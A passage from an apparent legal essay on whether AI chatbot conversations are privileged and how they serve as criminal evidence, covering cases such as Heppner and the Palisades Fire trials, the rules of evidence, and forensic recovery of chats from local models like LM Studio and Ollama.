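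*Warner* is weaker authority than later citations suggest. Patti had already denied this part of Gilbarco's motion because it came too late, and he also thought the request irrelevant or disproportionate. His discussion of ChatGPT was therefore one of several alternative grounds. His opinion is also consistent with Rakoff's on attorney-client privilege, because it cites cases holding that disclosure to a third party generally waives that privilege.

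*Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, counts at least eight opinions on AI conversations issued in about four months. No appeals court had reviewed any of them. The main ones divide as follows.

| Case | Who used the AI tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | A criminal defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | No protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected as work product |
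| *Morgan v. V2X* | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool he had used for confidential documents |
| *Tym v. Cerno* | A plaintiff preparing his own filings | Protected "at this time and for this case only" |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital* | A representative of a company in the case | Most chats protected under Texas's broad rule |
| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil* | An expert witness | The expert's prompts had to be produced |

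Baker Donelson concludes that the rulings depend on whether the person using the AI is acting as their own advocate, like Warner, or has lawyers and acts without them, like Heppner, rather than on whether the case is civil or criminal. This distinction explains most of the results but fits *Tate Group* poorly, because a company normally has to appear in court through a lawyer. The judge in that case disagreed with *Heppner*, read the chats privately and protected most of them. A represented party can therefore sometimes protect research done with AI, at least in a civil case under a generous state rule.

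At least one judge has blocked a subpoena sent to OpenAI itself. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a New York lawsuit in which a lender sought the prompts, uploads and replies of Recchio, a defendant without a lawyer. Recchio said that disclosure would expose his research, drafts and strategy, and Justice Fischer agreed on 4 June 2026. The Stored Communications Act might have blocked the subpoena anyway.

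These civil rulings offer limited help to criminal defendants, because most defendants have lawyers and many incriminating chats predate any investigation. Someone who asks a chatbot how to hide money is not preparing for litigation merely because they are later prosecuted.

### *United States v. Kim* and warrants to OpenAI

Heppner's documents were a small, identifiable set that he had kept at home, but a warrant to a provider can capture research for a legal defence along with everything else in an account. Richard Kim, the former chief executive of Zero Edge, faced this problem in June 2026 while awaiting trial on charges of defrauding investors.

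*Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* (Lee, 2026) reports that Kim's lawyers objected on 15 June to a demand for his ChatGPT records. The demand is described as a subpoena in the headline but as a warrant in the judge's order. The lawyers argued that the demand was too broad, covered the wrong dates and would reveal work product and the substance of his conversations with them. Judge Lorna Schofield told OpenAI not to respond until she had ruled.

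Schofield then refused to quash the warrant. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, Kim had said that he used AI for "case-related research", and prosecutors replied with much the same arguments that had succeeded in *Heppner*. Schofield did not decide who was right and left Kim free to claim privilege over specific items later. *Kim* shows that a warrant may stand even if the account might contain privileged material, but it is not a second ruling that chatbot conversations lack privilege.

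Claiming privilege later is less useful if prosecutors have already read the defence's plans. In cases involving lawyers' files, the government often has a separate team screen the material first, and the two sides can also agree to set documents aside, as they did in *Heppner*. Kim could at least ask for something similar because he knew about the warrant, but a suspect cannot if a secrecy order stops the provider from telling them about it.

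### Was *Heppner* rightly decided?

Most of the disagreement concerns what Rakoff said about confidentiality. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) think he reached the correct result but should have stopped once he found that no lawyer was involved. If Heppner had searched Google for defences to securities fraud, or discussed his case with a knowledgeable friend, those exchanges would not have been privileged either.

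Curl and Kshirsagar object that Rakoff made a defendant's confidentiality depend on a company's privacy policy. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have similar terms, so his reasoning could threaten the privilege for any document that a client writes with online software. Courts and the American Bar Association generally accept that lawyers may store client files with such services if they take reasonable precautions. Curl and Kshirsagar also worry about cost, because a client who uses an AI translator to talk to a lawyer might lose the privilege that they could keep by paying $50 to $150 an hour for a human interpreter.

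The New York City Bar Association adds that a privacy policy mainly gives notice of what a company does with data. Users probably don't read it, and even reading it is different from agreeing that a conversation need not stay private. Customers should not lose confidentiality because a provider admits it must obey court orders. This is a good argument about compelled disclosure, but it doesn't fully answer Rakoff, because the policy he cited also allowed Anthropic to disclose data without a subpoena.

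Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a legal AI company, go further, arguing that Rakoff mistook a computational tool for a person. They say that disclosure to a third party should matter only if the recipient could testify, choose to reveal the secret or be forced to produce it, and that Claude can do none of these things. But Anthropic's employees can testify, and the company can produce its logs. The comparison with email is more persuasive, because email companies can produce messages too, yet nobody thinks a client loses privilege by writing to a lawyer through Gmail.

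*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends *Heppner* against McCormack and Klapper. It points out that Anthropic may train on consumers' prompts, and that researchers have extracted long passages of copyrighted books from Claude and other models. A distinctive prompt might in theory reappear in a reply to a stranger. The New York City Bar Association considers this very unlikely, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data and a user's private prompt would appear at most once. The Bar Association's argument is stronger. The saved log is the more serious risk to confidentiality, and that risk exists whether or not the model has memorised the prompt.

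Langan and colleagues are more convincing about work product. For more than 20 years, the Second Circuit has described the protection in criminal cases as covering material prepared by or at the request of counsel, and a trial judge must follow that description. Critics who want the broader civil rule applied to defendants like Heppner need to persuade an appeals court.

Rakoff drew part of his reasoning from *Against an AI Privilege* (Robbins, 2025), an essay the law professor Ira Robbins published three months before the ruling. The essay argues that existing privileges depend on a relationship with someone, such as a licensed professional, who owes the client duties and can be disciplined for breaking them. No such relationship exists with Claude. This supports Rakoff's main holding but does not show that Heppner disclosed his secrets to the public by typing them into an account.

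### Confidentiality and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment can protect a conversation that isn't privileged. Suppose a woman emails a friend a summary of her lawyer's advice. Under *Warshak*, the police need a warrant to get the email from her provider. But she has probably lost the privilege by sharing the advice with an outsider. If so, police with a warrant can read the email and prosecutors can use it.

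The Fourth Amendment regulates how the government obtains evidence, and a proper warrant satisfies it. Privilege keeps evidence out even when the government obtained it lawfully. Because this can permanently deprive a court of the truth, judges interpret privilege narrowly and require more secrecy from people who claim it than the Fourth Amendment does.

The New York City Bar Association acknowledges that the two tests differ, yet calls Fourth Amendment case law a "floor" below which protection against waiver should never drop. The example of the email to a friend shows that current law has no such floor. Fourth Amendment cases are still useful evidence of what people reasonably expect from technology. The judge in *Morgan* used *Carpenter* and *Warshak* this way when she asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all confidentiality.

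The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*, four months after *Heppner*, weakens one part of Rakoff's reasoning. He quoted Judge Stein's remark, from the *New York Times* litigation, that ChatGPT users "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations. In *Chatrie*, six justices refused to apply that kind of reasoning to phone-location data. A judge who wanted to protect an AI conversation could cite Justice Kagan's point that using a service is not the same as wanting its provider to see the data.

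The judge would not have to do so, because *Chatrie* did not interpret privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar cite a 2024 Second Circuit decision that Google's terms did not extinguish a user's expectation of privacy in his emails "as against the government". Because that decision concerns only privacy from the government, it is of limited help to someone claiming privilege, who must show confidentiality from outsiders generally.

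*Chatrie* therefore does not change the result in *Heppner*. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers did not tell him to use it. *Chatrie* would not have affected the search either, because the FBI took the documents from his home with a warrant.

### The same case with a local model

If Heppner had typed the same prompts into an open-weight model on his laptop and saved the replies there, the FBI could have seized the conversation under the same warrant. But no company would have received it, so Rakoff would have had no privacy policy to cite. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists the use of a non-public tool among the questions Rakoff left open.

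Most of the ruling would still go against Heppner if he had used a local model. A local model offers better confidentiality, but like Claude, it is not a lawyer. His lawyers would not have directed him to use it, so his reports would still fail the Second Circuit's test for work product. Sharing them with counsel afterwards would not make them privileged. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) similarly warns that the court's reasoning applies to some business-grade services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions.

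But using a local model would improve his position in two ways. First, he could argue that the reports were his own notes for a meeting with his lawyers. Rakoff contrasted the Claude documents with confidential notes that a client prepares for an attorney, and the only difference Rakoff gave was that Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with a third party. That difference would not apply to a local model, because using one doesn't send the notes to a third party.

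Curl and Kshirsagar think that if the FBI had seized a legal pad of notes from Heppner's desk before he gave it to his lawyers, the notes probably would not have been privileged. Rakoff's contrast suggests otherwise, at least if the client could show that he wrote the notes for his lawyers rather than deciding later to share them. A court might protect the prompts more readily than the AI's replies, which the client did not write.

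If Heppner had used a model that ran on his own computer, he would also have a much better claim to protect what his lawyers had told him. Rakoff wrote in a footnote that Heppner waived any privilege in that information by giving it to Claude and Anthropic. A client who repeats legal advice to a program on his own computer has told nobody, just as if he had copied it into a diary. Prosecutors might get the rest of the file without the passages that reveal the advice. The client could lose that protection if the program sent those passages to an online service, so he would need to know what it does with them.

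Heppner's position would be strongest if his lawyers had told him to use the local model. They could then argue that the model was helping them advise him, as the accountant did in *Kovel*, and the reports could qualify as work product. It is less certain that direction from counsel would help with Claude. If sending prompts to Anthropic destroys confidentiality, it is hard to see why a lawyer's instruction would restore it. Rakoff did not explain how his remark about *Kovel* fits with his reading of the privacy policy.

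Local models may also help in civil cases, where judges have begun to restrict which AI tools people can use with an opponent's documents. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, the court barred the parties from uploading discovery material to open AI tools but allowed closed, secure ones. The order in *Morgan* allows confidential documents only in tools whose providers promise not to train on or disclose the documents, and to delete them on request. The judge accepted that this would exclude most free and cheap consumer services, which is hard on people without lawyers. A free local model could serve the purpose of both orders if the litigant has a suitable computer and can set up the model.

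### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman has urged lawmakers to create a privilege for conversations with AI. But in the privacy suit that MediaPost reported, OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the plaintiff's consent to disclosure. The two positions are compatible, since Altman wants to change the law and the lawyers were relying on current law. Still, a legislature would have reason to ask what OpenAI would give up in return for the privilege.

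Some lawyers support privilege for AI conversations because AI makes clients better informed. *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn't Be* (Above the Law, 2026), by a practising attorney, supports clients researching their own cases, even if they sometimes arrive with unlawful contract terms or implausible strategies, and asks why courts can't simply recognise a privilege. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (Roth and Wexler, 2026) describes a split between commentators who would reject any privilege claim unless a lawyer took part in or directed the conversation and those who see Claude as a tool like Google Docs or a notepad.

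Robbins considers a privilege for AI conversations premature under present technological, social and institutional conditions. The best case for one, as he presents it, is that people ask chatbots about matters they might not raise with a professional because of stigma, shame or cost. A privilege could encourage them to be candid, protect their autonomy and promote more responsible use of AI.

A lawyer who reveals a client's secrets can lose the right to practise, but an AI company can set much of its own policy on who reads conversations. A statute could impose a duty of confidentiality on AI companies, which would answer part of Robbins's objection. It would also restrict their ability to review chats and report dangerous users.

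Deciding which conversations an AI privilege should cover would be harder. People use the same chatbot for legal questions, recipes and, occasionally, planning crimes. Attorney-client privilege does not protect someone who seeks a lawyer's help to commit a future crime, and an AI privilege would need a similar exception. Otherwise, a person who asked a chatbot how to disguise an arson could keep some of the best evidence of intent from the jury. But to apply the exception, judges would have to review many disputed chats privately.

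The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that privacy laws, redactions and limits on further disclosure can reduce the harm when courts order companies to produce chats, but protect much less than a privilege would. Curl and Kshirsagar would leave companies' use of data to consumer protection law and have the American Bar Association issue guidance on how lawyers can direct clients' use of AI. The New York City Bar Association recommends that lawyers warn clients in writing about using chatbots on their own.

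A narrower change would help defendants like Heppner without protecting every conversation with an AI. Appeals courts could extend work-product protection in criminal cases to material that defendants prepare for their own defence, even if no lawyer requested it and the police found it under a warrant. The civil rule already protects a party's own preparation, and the criminal discovery rule that Heppner cited mentions documents made by the defendant. The change would protect his reports on how to answer the charges, whether he wrote them with Claude, with a local model or by hand, but not any conversation in which he planned the fraud.

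## Criminal cases in which AI conversations were used as evidence

Police and prosecutors have used AI conversations to identify an unknown user and to show what a suspect knew. In the trials over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, they also used them to explain why a man might have wanted to start a fire.

### Identity, knowledge and threats

In the 2025 Maine case, the prompts were unrelated to the crime. An undercover agent had been talking online to the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material, and knew him only by a username. The man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and repeated some of his prompts and the responses. According to the Congressional Research Service, he asked in one prompt what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*. The warrant required OpenAI to supply that user's name, login details, session history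 and IP addresses for April 2025.

In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn reports that OpenAI apparently answered the warrant with a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public, and that the government has arrested a suspect. She thought a false match highly unlikely, because the account had to contain one specific prompt and two long, specific replies. The replies were probably the better identifier, because two people might ask the same question about Sherlock Holmes, but a chatbot rarely gives the same long answer twice.

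The FBI's warrant for Grok prompts was more conventional, since agents already suspected the person who had typed them.

Police in the vandalism case say the suspect let them search his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields and otherwise damaging vehicles. Someone who asks that question at least suspects that the act is an offence. Asking it just after somebody has smashed a row of windshields nearby comes close to an admission.

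In a much more serious case, South Korean police used a suspect's ChatGPT history as evidence of what she knew. In February 2026 they accused a 21-year-old woman in Seoul of killing two men with drinks laced with sedatives. She said she had not known the mixture could be fatal. Police examined her phone and said she had asked ChatGPT about taking sleeping pills with alcohol, including whether it could kill someone. They then raised the accusation to murder.

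TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) reports a Florida case in which OpenAI contacted the FBI because a user, Darren Zhou, had repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Local police identified the woman and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages. They used the chats as evidence that his threats were credible. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation. The messages were evidence of stalking even without the chats, but the police might never have looked for them if OpenAI had not contacted the FBI.

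### The Palisades Fire trials

Two juries in Los Angeles have considered Jonathan Rinderknecht's ChatGPT history. While driving for Uber on New Year's Eve 2024, he dropped off a passenger in Pacific Palisades and then walked up to a hilltop clearing. A fire broke out just below the clearing at about 12:12 a.m., and firefighters believed they had put it out. According to prosecutors, it smouldered among roots until strong winds revived it six days later as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people.

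The prosecutor conceded that nobody saw Rinderknecht start the fire, as MyNewsLA's *Jury Deliberations Underway in Second Palisades Arson Trial* (2026) reported. The government therefore had to build its case from phone locations, camera footage, analysis of the burned ground, his statements to investigators and evidence of his state of mind.

Much of the evidence about Rinderknecht's state of mind came from ChatGPT. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind*, reported that investigators obtained more than 40 search warrants for his home, car and digital records. The lead agent, Michael Montevidoni of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), read more than 8,000 of his interactions with the chatbot. Ding and Weber (2026), in *Prosecutors paint Palisades Fire suspect as a premeditated arsonist in opening statements*,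 reported that prosecutors introduced records from his phone, from OpenAI, and from his email, Uber and social media accounts.

Rinderknecht typed the most important prompt about five minutes after the fire began. ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) gives the sequence. A camera first picked up the fire at 12:12:01. Thirty seconds later, he tried to call 911 but apparently had no signal. He kept trying as he walked down the hill, and a call connected at about 12:17. During that call, he opened the ChatGPT app and asked whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes. ChatGPT answered yes and explained why. A three-minute recording he made of his phone's screen captured both the calls and the question. The ATF agent inferred that he wanted to preserve proof of himself trying to help and to create evidence for an innocent explanation.

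The complaint also quoted older prompts. In July 2024 Rinderknecht had asked for a "dystopian painting" in which a forest burns, a crowd runs from it, and the poor press against a gate while the rich laugh on the other side. In November he told ChatGPT that he had burned his Bible and felt liberated. He had told a relative about the Bible in August, so this was probably true, but it is weak evidence that he set fire to a hillside.

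At the first trial, in June 2026, prosecutors argued that Rinderknecht wanted revenge on society, and they showed jurors the burning-forest prompt in their opening statement. Montevidoni testified that Rinderknecht used ChatGPT like a "diary" and had asked it for an image of Mother Nature on one side and corporations on the other, according to MyNewsLA's *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony* (2026). Luciano-Adams reported that Rinderknecht had also asked the chatbot, "Why am I so angry all the time?" She also reported an exchange from the summer of 2025 in which, Montevidoni said, Rinderknecht asked for the address of DoorDash's chief executive and said he was going to kill the executive.

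Before the trial, Judge Anne Hwang barred prosecutors from showing AI-generated images of a burning city that they said Rinderknecht had created, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Jurors still saw the wording of some of his image requests. Hwang told jurors that the ChatGPT records and internet searches were not evidence that he had committed the arson, and that they could consider them only when assessing his possible motive, state of mind or intent.

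Rinderknecht's lawyer, Steve Haney, pointed out that his client had never asked for an image of a fire he had set himself, told ChatGPT that he wanted to set one, or searched for anything about arson. The jury deadlocked, with ten of the twelve favouring acquittal. Haney said they had found that the government's case "was not strong", according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026). Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, later said he believed the jurors had considered matters not in evidence.

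Prosecutors narrowed the charges and tried again in November. Ding (2026), in *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire*, described a more tightly organised case, with less about Rinderknecht's resentment of the rich and more about where he was when the fire started. Prosecutors still used the cigarette question, which they said was part of his attempt to create an alibi. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*, Haney complained that they had also introduced a theory about cigarettes that was absent from the first trial and contradicted their claim that he used a lighter. On 20 November the jury convicted Rinderknecht on both counts. He faces at least five years in prison when the judge sentences him in March 2027.

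There is little evidence that prosecutors won because they relied less on the diary. The second trial had different jurors and a narrower first charge, and Rinderknecht's testimony seems to have hurt him. One juror, who began deliberations thinking him not guilty, told Ding that this testimony was the strongest evidence of guilt. Rinderknecht had said that he was on the hill and neither smelled a fire nor saw fireworks, and the juror noted that nobody else was up there. The two trials do show that thousands of unhappy messages to a chatbot could not make up for an otherwise weak case, at least in the view of ten people who heard about them at length.

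A local model probably would not have kept the cigarette question from investigators, because Rinderknecht's own screen recording preserved it on his phone. It might have protected the diary. Investigators seized his devices in January 2025, so he wrote that summer's prompts on another device, and OpenAI could supply them whatever device he had used. Investigators never got into the full contents of his iCloud account, or into files on his computer that could be opened only with Tor, a browser that hides its user's connection. After they interviewed him, he asked ChatGPT how to make sure that everything in an iCloud account was gone. Montevidoni told the jury that Rinderknecht had expressed paranoia to ChatGPT about government surveillance. He evidently knew something about hiding data, but he kept confiding in a hosted system.

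### What twelve cases can show

According to TechSpot, the *Washington Post* reviewed public court cases in August 2026 and found 12 over two years that cited chatbot conversations. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, gives the figure as at least 12. The count includes civil cases. In one, a teenager sued four social media companies, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history and found that he had asked about a possible million-dollar settlement.

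Twelve is certainly too low an estimate of how often investigators read AI conversations, since OpenAI alone reports far more government requests for content. Many investigations never produce a public document that quotes a chat, because the papers stay sealed, the suspect pleads guilty early, or the chats are irrelevant to the case.

The count is even less useful for judging how good the evidence is, because nobody publishes how many chat histories police search without finding anything. Reporters also notice some cases more than others, so the list will include a fire that destroyed a famous neighbourhood but probably not a burglary in which police read the suspect's chats.

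None of the cases described here relied on a conversation with a local language model, and no such prosecution appears to be widely known. The nearest example is a 2024 case in which federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make obscene images of children. They cited prompts that investigators had found on his laptop.

The lack of known cases involving local models is weak evidence that these models keep conversations away from the police. Far more people use ChatGPT than local models, and journalists looking for AI evidence search for ChatGPT by name. Court papers might list a saved LM Studio session only as another file from a laptop, so a case could easily have gone unnoticed.

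### Getting a conversation before a jury

In federal court, the Federal Rules of Evidence govern whether jurors can see a conversation log. Most states have similar rules. The main rules weren't written for chatbots, but courts have long applied them to emails and text messages, which raise most of the same problems.

The prosecution must first authenticate the log. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept it as genuine. Showing who typed the messages is usually harder, because families share accounts, people leave laptops unlocked, and an old phone may stay logged in for years. A billing record shows who pays for an account. To show who was using it at a particular moment, prosecutors can add the IP address, the phone's location, or details in the chat that few other people would know.

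It was easy to show that Rinderknecht had asked the cigarette question, because the phone that recorded it was on a call to 911 at the time and the jury could hear his voice. The Maine suspect also linked himself to a ChatGPT account by repeating its contents to an agent, but prosecutors would still have to prove that he was the person behind the username.

Hosted logs are easier to authenticate because, under Rule 902, a qualified employee can certify in writing that the records came from the company's systems and that the company keeps them in the ordinary course of business. The defence must get notice and a fair chance to object, but usually nobody from OpenAI has to attend the trial. The certificate does not establish who was typing, so a defendant can still argue that someone else, such as a flatmate, wrote the messages.

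No company can certify the conversation history of a local model. A forensic examiner can certify under the same rule that the copy in court matches the data on the seized disk, normally by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. A match shows that nobody changed the file after the police copied it, but not that it was unaltered before then, and a saved session is an ordinary file that anyone with access to the computer might edit. Prosecutors will therefore more often need the examiner to testify about how the program writes its files and whether the dates are reliable, which lets defence lawyers cross-examine the examiner.

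The next objection is hearsay. Courts generally exclude a statement made outside the trial if a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. This rarely keeps out a defendant's prompts, because Rule 801 exempts a party's own statements when the other side offers them. Many prompts also fall outside the hearsay rule because they assert nothing, such as the instruction "Draw a burning forest."

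The exemption covers only statements offered against the person who made them. Prosecutors may use Rinderknecht's complaints against him, but he could not rely on the exemption to introduce a prompt saying he loved the hills and would never harm them. He would need another legal basis, such as the exception for statements about a person's state of mind at the time.

Chatbot logs can make authorship unclear because people paste in articles, song lyrics, other people's messages and chapters of novels, then ask for a summary. All of this text appears in the log as the user's side of the conversation. Pasted text is not the user's own statement unless the user adopted it as true, and a log may not show where the pasting began. Prosecutors should have to establish that the defendant wrote a passage or adopted it as true before they read it to the jury as the defendant's words.

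A hearsay statement must come from a person, and federal appeals courts have held that output generated by a machine alone does not qualify. Prosecutors also seldom offer a chatbot's reply to prove that what it says is true. When ChatGPT told Rinderknecht that a smoker can be at fault for a fire, the reply mattered as context for his question, not as a statement of the law. In Seoul, the reply may matter because the suspect presumably read it. In Maine, the replies served to identify an account, whether or not they were true.

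Jurors could still misuse a chatbot's reply. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026), they heard that ChatGPT had told Rinderknecht the scenes he wanted were too violent, and that he swore at it. The swearing is evidence of his temper, but the refusal reflects how OpenAI had set up ChatGPT, which also refuses many harmless requests. A juror might nevertheless take the refusal as the judgment of an impartial observer who had seen something disturbing in him.

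Selective quotation is a bigger worry with a log of 8,000 interactions than with a single letter. The jury sees a few dozen at most, and a government agent has usually chosen them. Under Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a statement, the other can demand any further part that fairness requires the jury to see at the same time. Since a 2023 amendment, the other side can do so even if the addition would otherwise be hearsay. A defendant could use the rule to add the line "this is for my screenplay", or the earlier reply in which the chatbot suggested the idea. It is much less certain that he could add 200 cheerful conversations from other days. Those would help show that the angry ones were unusual, but they do not complete or explain any particular prompt.

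A judge may also exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Rule 404 forbids using someone's other bad acts only to show that they are the kind of person who would commit the crime, but it allows those acts as evidence of motive, intent or knowledge. This restriction is hard to enforce because almost any angry chat can be described as evidence of motive.

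Judge Hwang seems right to have excluded the burning-city images. An image is more vivid than the request that produced it, and the model invented most of what the jury would have seen. Admitting the DoorDash exchange is harder to defend. Rinderknecht wrote it at least five months after the fire, so it is weak evidence of why he would have started one, and a stated plan to kill somebody is extremely prejudicial. Prosecutors could argue that it supported their picture of a man drawn to violence against the rich, but that is very close to arguing that he is dangerous and therefore probably did it. Haney called the angry text messages "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act" when he made a similar objection at the retrial.

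A proposed Rule 707 would require judges to apply the reliability standards for expert witnesses to some machine-generated evidence. The rule would cover output that a party offers without an expert and that would count as expert evidence if a person gave it. The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The rule was not in force in December 2026, and on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

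Even if the judiciary adopts it, Rule 707 will have little effect on ordinary chat logs, because prosecutors do not offer the AI's replies as expert conclusions. The rule would matter if the police gave all 8,000 conversations to an AI system, asked it what they revealed about the defendant's motives, and offered the answer in place of Montevidoni's testimony. Somebody will probably try this, because a human agent takes so long to read that much.

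### From a prompt to an intention

Once a log is in evidence, the jury has to decide what the prompts mean. A prompt supports guilt only to the extent that a guilty person would be more likely to type it than an innocent one. Its weight also depends on the other evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one arsonist in ten has asked a chatbot for pictures of burning forests, compared with one innocent user in a thousand. An arsonist is then a hundred times more likely than an innocent user to have written the prompt. If other evidence already puts the probability of a suspect's guilt at 50 percent, the prompt raises it to about 99 percent. But if police search for that prompt among a million users, only one of whom is an arsonist, they will find about a thousand innocent people and probably miss the arsonist. This is a good reason to trust a prompt less when police used it to find the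 suspect than when they found it after identifying the suspect by other means.

Nobody knows the numbers. The most important is how often innocent people type the same thing, and one in a thousand is surely too low for requests for pictures of fires, floods and ruined cities. OpenAI could make a rough estimate from its logs. Without one, an agent who calls a prompt suspicious is relying on intuition about what ordinary people ask chatbots, which includes some very odd things.

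Read in full, the burning-forest prompt describes a political painting in which the rich enjoy "watching the world burn down," and the artist plainly disapproves of them. The prompt is fair evidence that Rinderknecht resented the wealthy, but it is close to worthless as evidence that he liked the idea of starting fires. That would be true even if he had written it the night before the fire.

Curiosity also explains many searches. Montevidoni, the agent, found it suspicious that Rinderknecht had repeatedly searched for news of the Palisades Fire in the days after it started. Haney replied that much of Los Angeles had done the same. Montevidoni then pointed to the number and timing of the searches, which is a better argument only if he knew how often Rinderknecht's neighbours were searching. When Haney asked whether googling Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering a health insurance executive,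 makes someone an arsonist, Montevidoni conceded, "I don't see the connection."

The cigarette question is harder to interpret because a frightened person could have typed the same words. A man who had been smoking near dry brush might see a fire, panic, and want to know whether he was in trouble. He might also record his screen so that nobody could later claim he had failed to call for help. Rinderknecht gave investigators conflicting answers about whether he had smoked on the hill that night, which fits a frightened smoker as well as an arsonist.

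Most of the evidence that the question was a staged alibi comes from outside the log. Investigators concluded that a cigarette could not have started the fire in that night's weather, and that the fire grew too fast for a cigarette to be the cause. Location data contradicted the defendant's account of where he was when he first saw the flames. The question's wording is consistent with either a staged alibi or real worry, so the jury's reading of it would depend on whether they accepted this other evidence.

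Even a direct statement of intent to a chatbot may be weak evidence that the person meant it. Rinderknecht told ChatGPT that he was going to kill an executive, but prosecutors charged him only with arson. Zhou's threats were more credible because he was also sending messages to the woman he described. People tell chatbots they will do things they don't intend to do, partly because no one seems to be listening. There is no good data on how often they follow through.

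Prompts are usually better evidence of knowledge than of intention. A novelist, a worried parent and a poisoner may all ask whether sleeping pills and alcohol can kill. Once they have read a correct answer, all three know that the combination can be fatal, whatever their reasons for asking. A defendant who says she was researching a story therefore does not rebut the claim that she knew the drink was dangerous. Prosecutors still have to prove that she was the one who asked and that she asked before she poured the drink, so the times in the log and evidence of who was using the phone are as important as the text of the conversation.

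## Forensic experiments on local models, and model files as evidence

To recover a conversation with a local model, an examiner has to find it on the device. Murtuza ran the same ten prompts through LM Studio, Ollama and llama.cpp to measure how much an examiner can recover from each. The comparison showed that the three programs keep very different records.

### What Murtuza recovered

In August 2025, Murtuza installed each program on clean virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. Some ran Windows 11 and others ran Ubuntu, a version of Linux, making six combinations of program and operating system. Murtuza copied each disk before and after the installation, then compared the copies to see what the program had added.

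The prompts included a question about making a cake, a request for a short program, and an invented keyword that would be easy to search for. After the session, Murtuza shut each machine down normally and searched the disk for the conversation.

| Program and how the user reached it | Prompts on the disk | Replies on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio, chat window | All ten | All ten |
| Ollama, command line | All ten | None |
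| Ollama, through another program | None in the history file | None in the history file |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the command that starts it | Yes, in the operating system's own command history | None |
| llama.cpp, interactive chat | None | None |

Results were much the same on Windows and Linux. They depended almost entirely on the program's design and how the user entered the prompt. For example, if someone includes a question in the command that starts llama.cpp, the operating system saves it with other recent commands, though llama.cpp itself does not.

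Besides the chats, LM Studio may store a copy of any document the user attaches and a separate copy of its text. Both can remain after the user deletes the original document and the conversation. The program also keeps a history of requests from other software to the model, which never appear in the chat window. Ollama's server log can show when the program started, when it loaded a model and when requests arrived. It may include the full text of prompts and replies, but only if the user has turned on detailed logging.

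Murtuza also copied the machines' working memory during the chats, because the text of an interactive llama.cpp session may exist only there. However, the study's recovery rates are for the disk, and police who find a laptop switched off will not have the same chance to copy its memory.

The study has several limits. Its clean machines and unencrypted disks made the examiner's job easier, its imagined suspect had no special skill at avoiding an investigation, and it has only one author. Murtuza describes LM Studio's deleted chat files as highly recoverable, but how long deleted data survives varies greatly between drives, and virtual machines are a poor guide to this.

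A recovery rate of 100 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. A program that saves the first prompt in a session will nearly always save the next nine, so testing ten prompts adds little to testing one. The tests show where a program stores its history, but they do not provide the known error rate that a judge may ask for under *Daubert*.

The study also describes LM Studio inconsistently, listing version 0.3.24 but naming installer files for version 0.2.22, perhaps because the program updated itself. The version matters because, according to Murtuza, LM Studio changed how it stores models in version 0.3.16, so an examiner would need to repeat the test on the version the suspect had.

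None of this undermines the main finding, which other researchers could check in an afternoon. The earlier experiments on phone apps and on ChatGPT's Windows program also suggest that what survives depends heavily on the particular app and on whether the device is still running.

### Local records compared with a provider's log

One of Murtuza's scenarios involves an employee who feeds company secrets to a local model because it will leave no trace on the network. If the employee used LM Studio, though, their computer probably holds the whole conversation and perhaps the text of the stolen document. Ollama leaves a partial record, and an interactive llama.cpp session leaves almost none after the computer has been switched off. Even then, the model file is likely to be on the disk, and Windows keeps its own records of which programs have run.

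A local history can be as complete as a provider's log, but it can also have hidden gaps. Ollama's history file does not show whether the user sent other prompts through a different program, so a question's absence from the file is weak evidence that the user never asked it.

Missing replies can hurt the prosecution or the defense. If the suspect in the Seoul poisoning case had used Ollama's command line, the police might have found her question about sleeping pills and alcohol but not the answer that the mixture could kill. A defendant might want the replies to show that the model's advice was harmless or rested on a misreading of the question.

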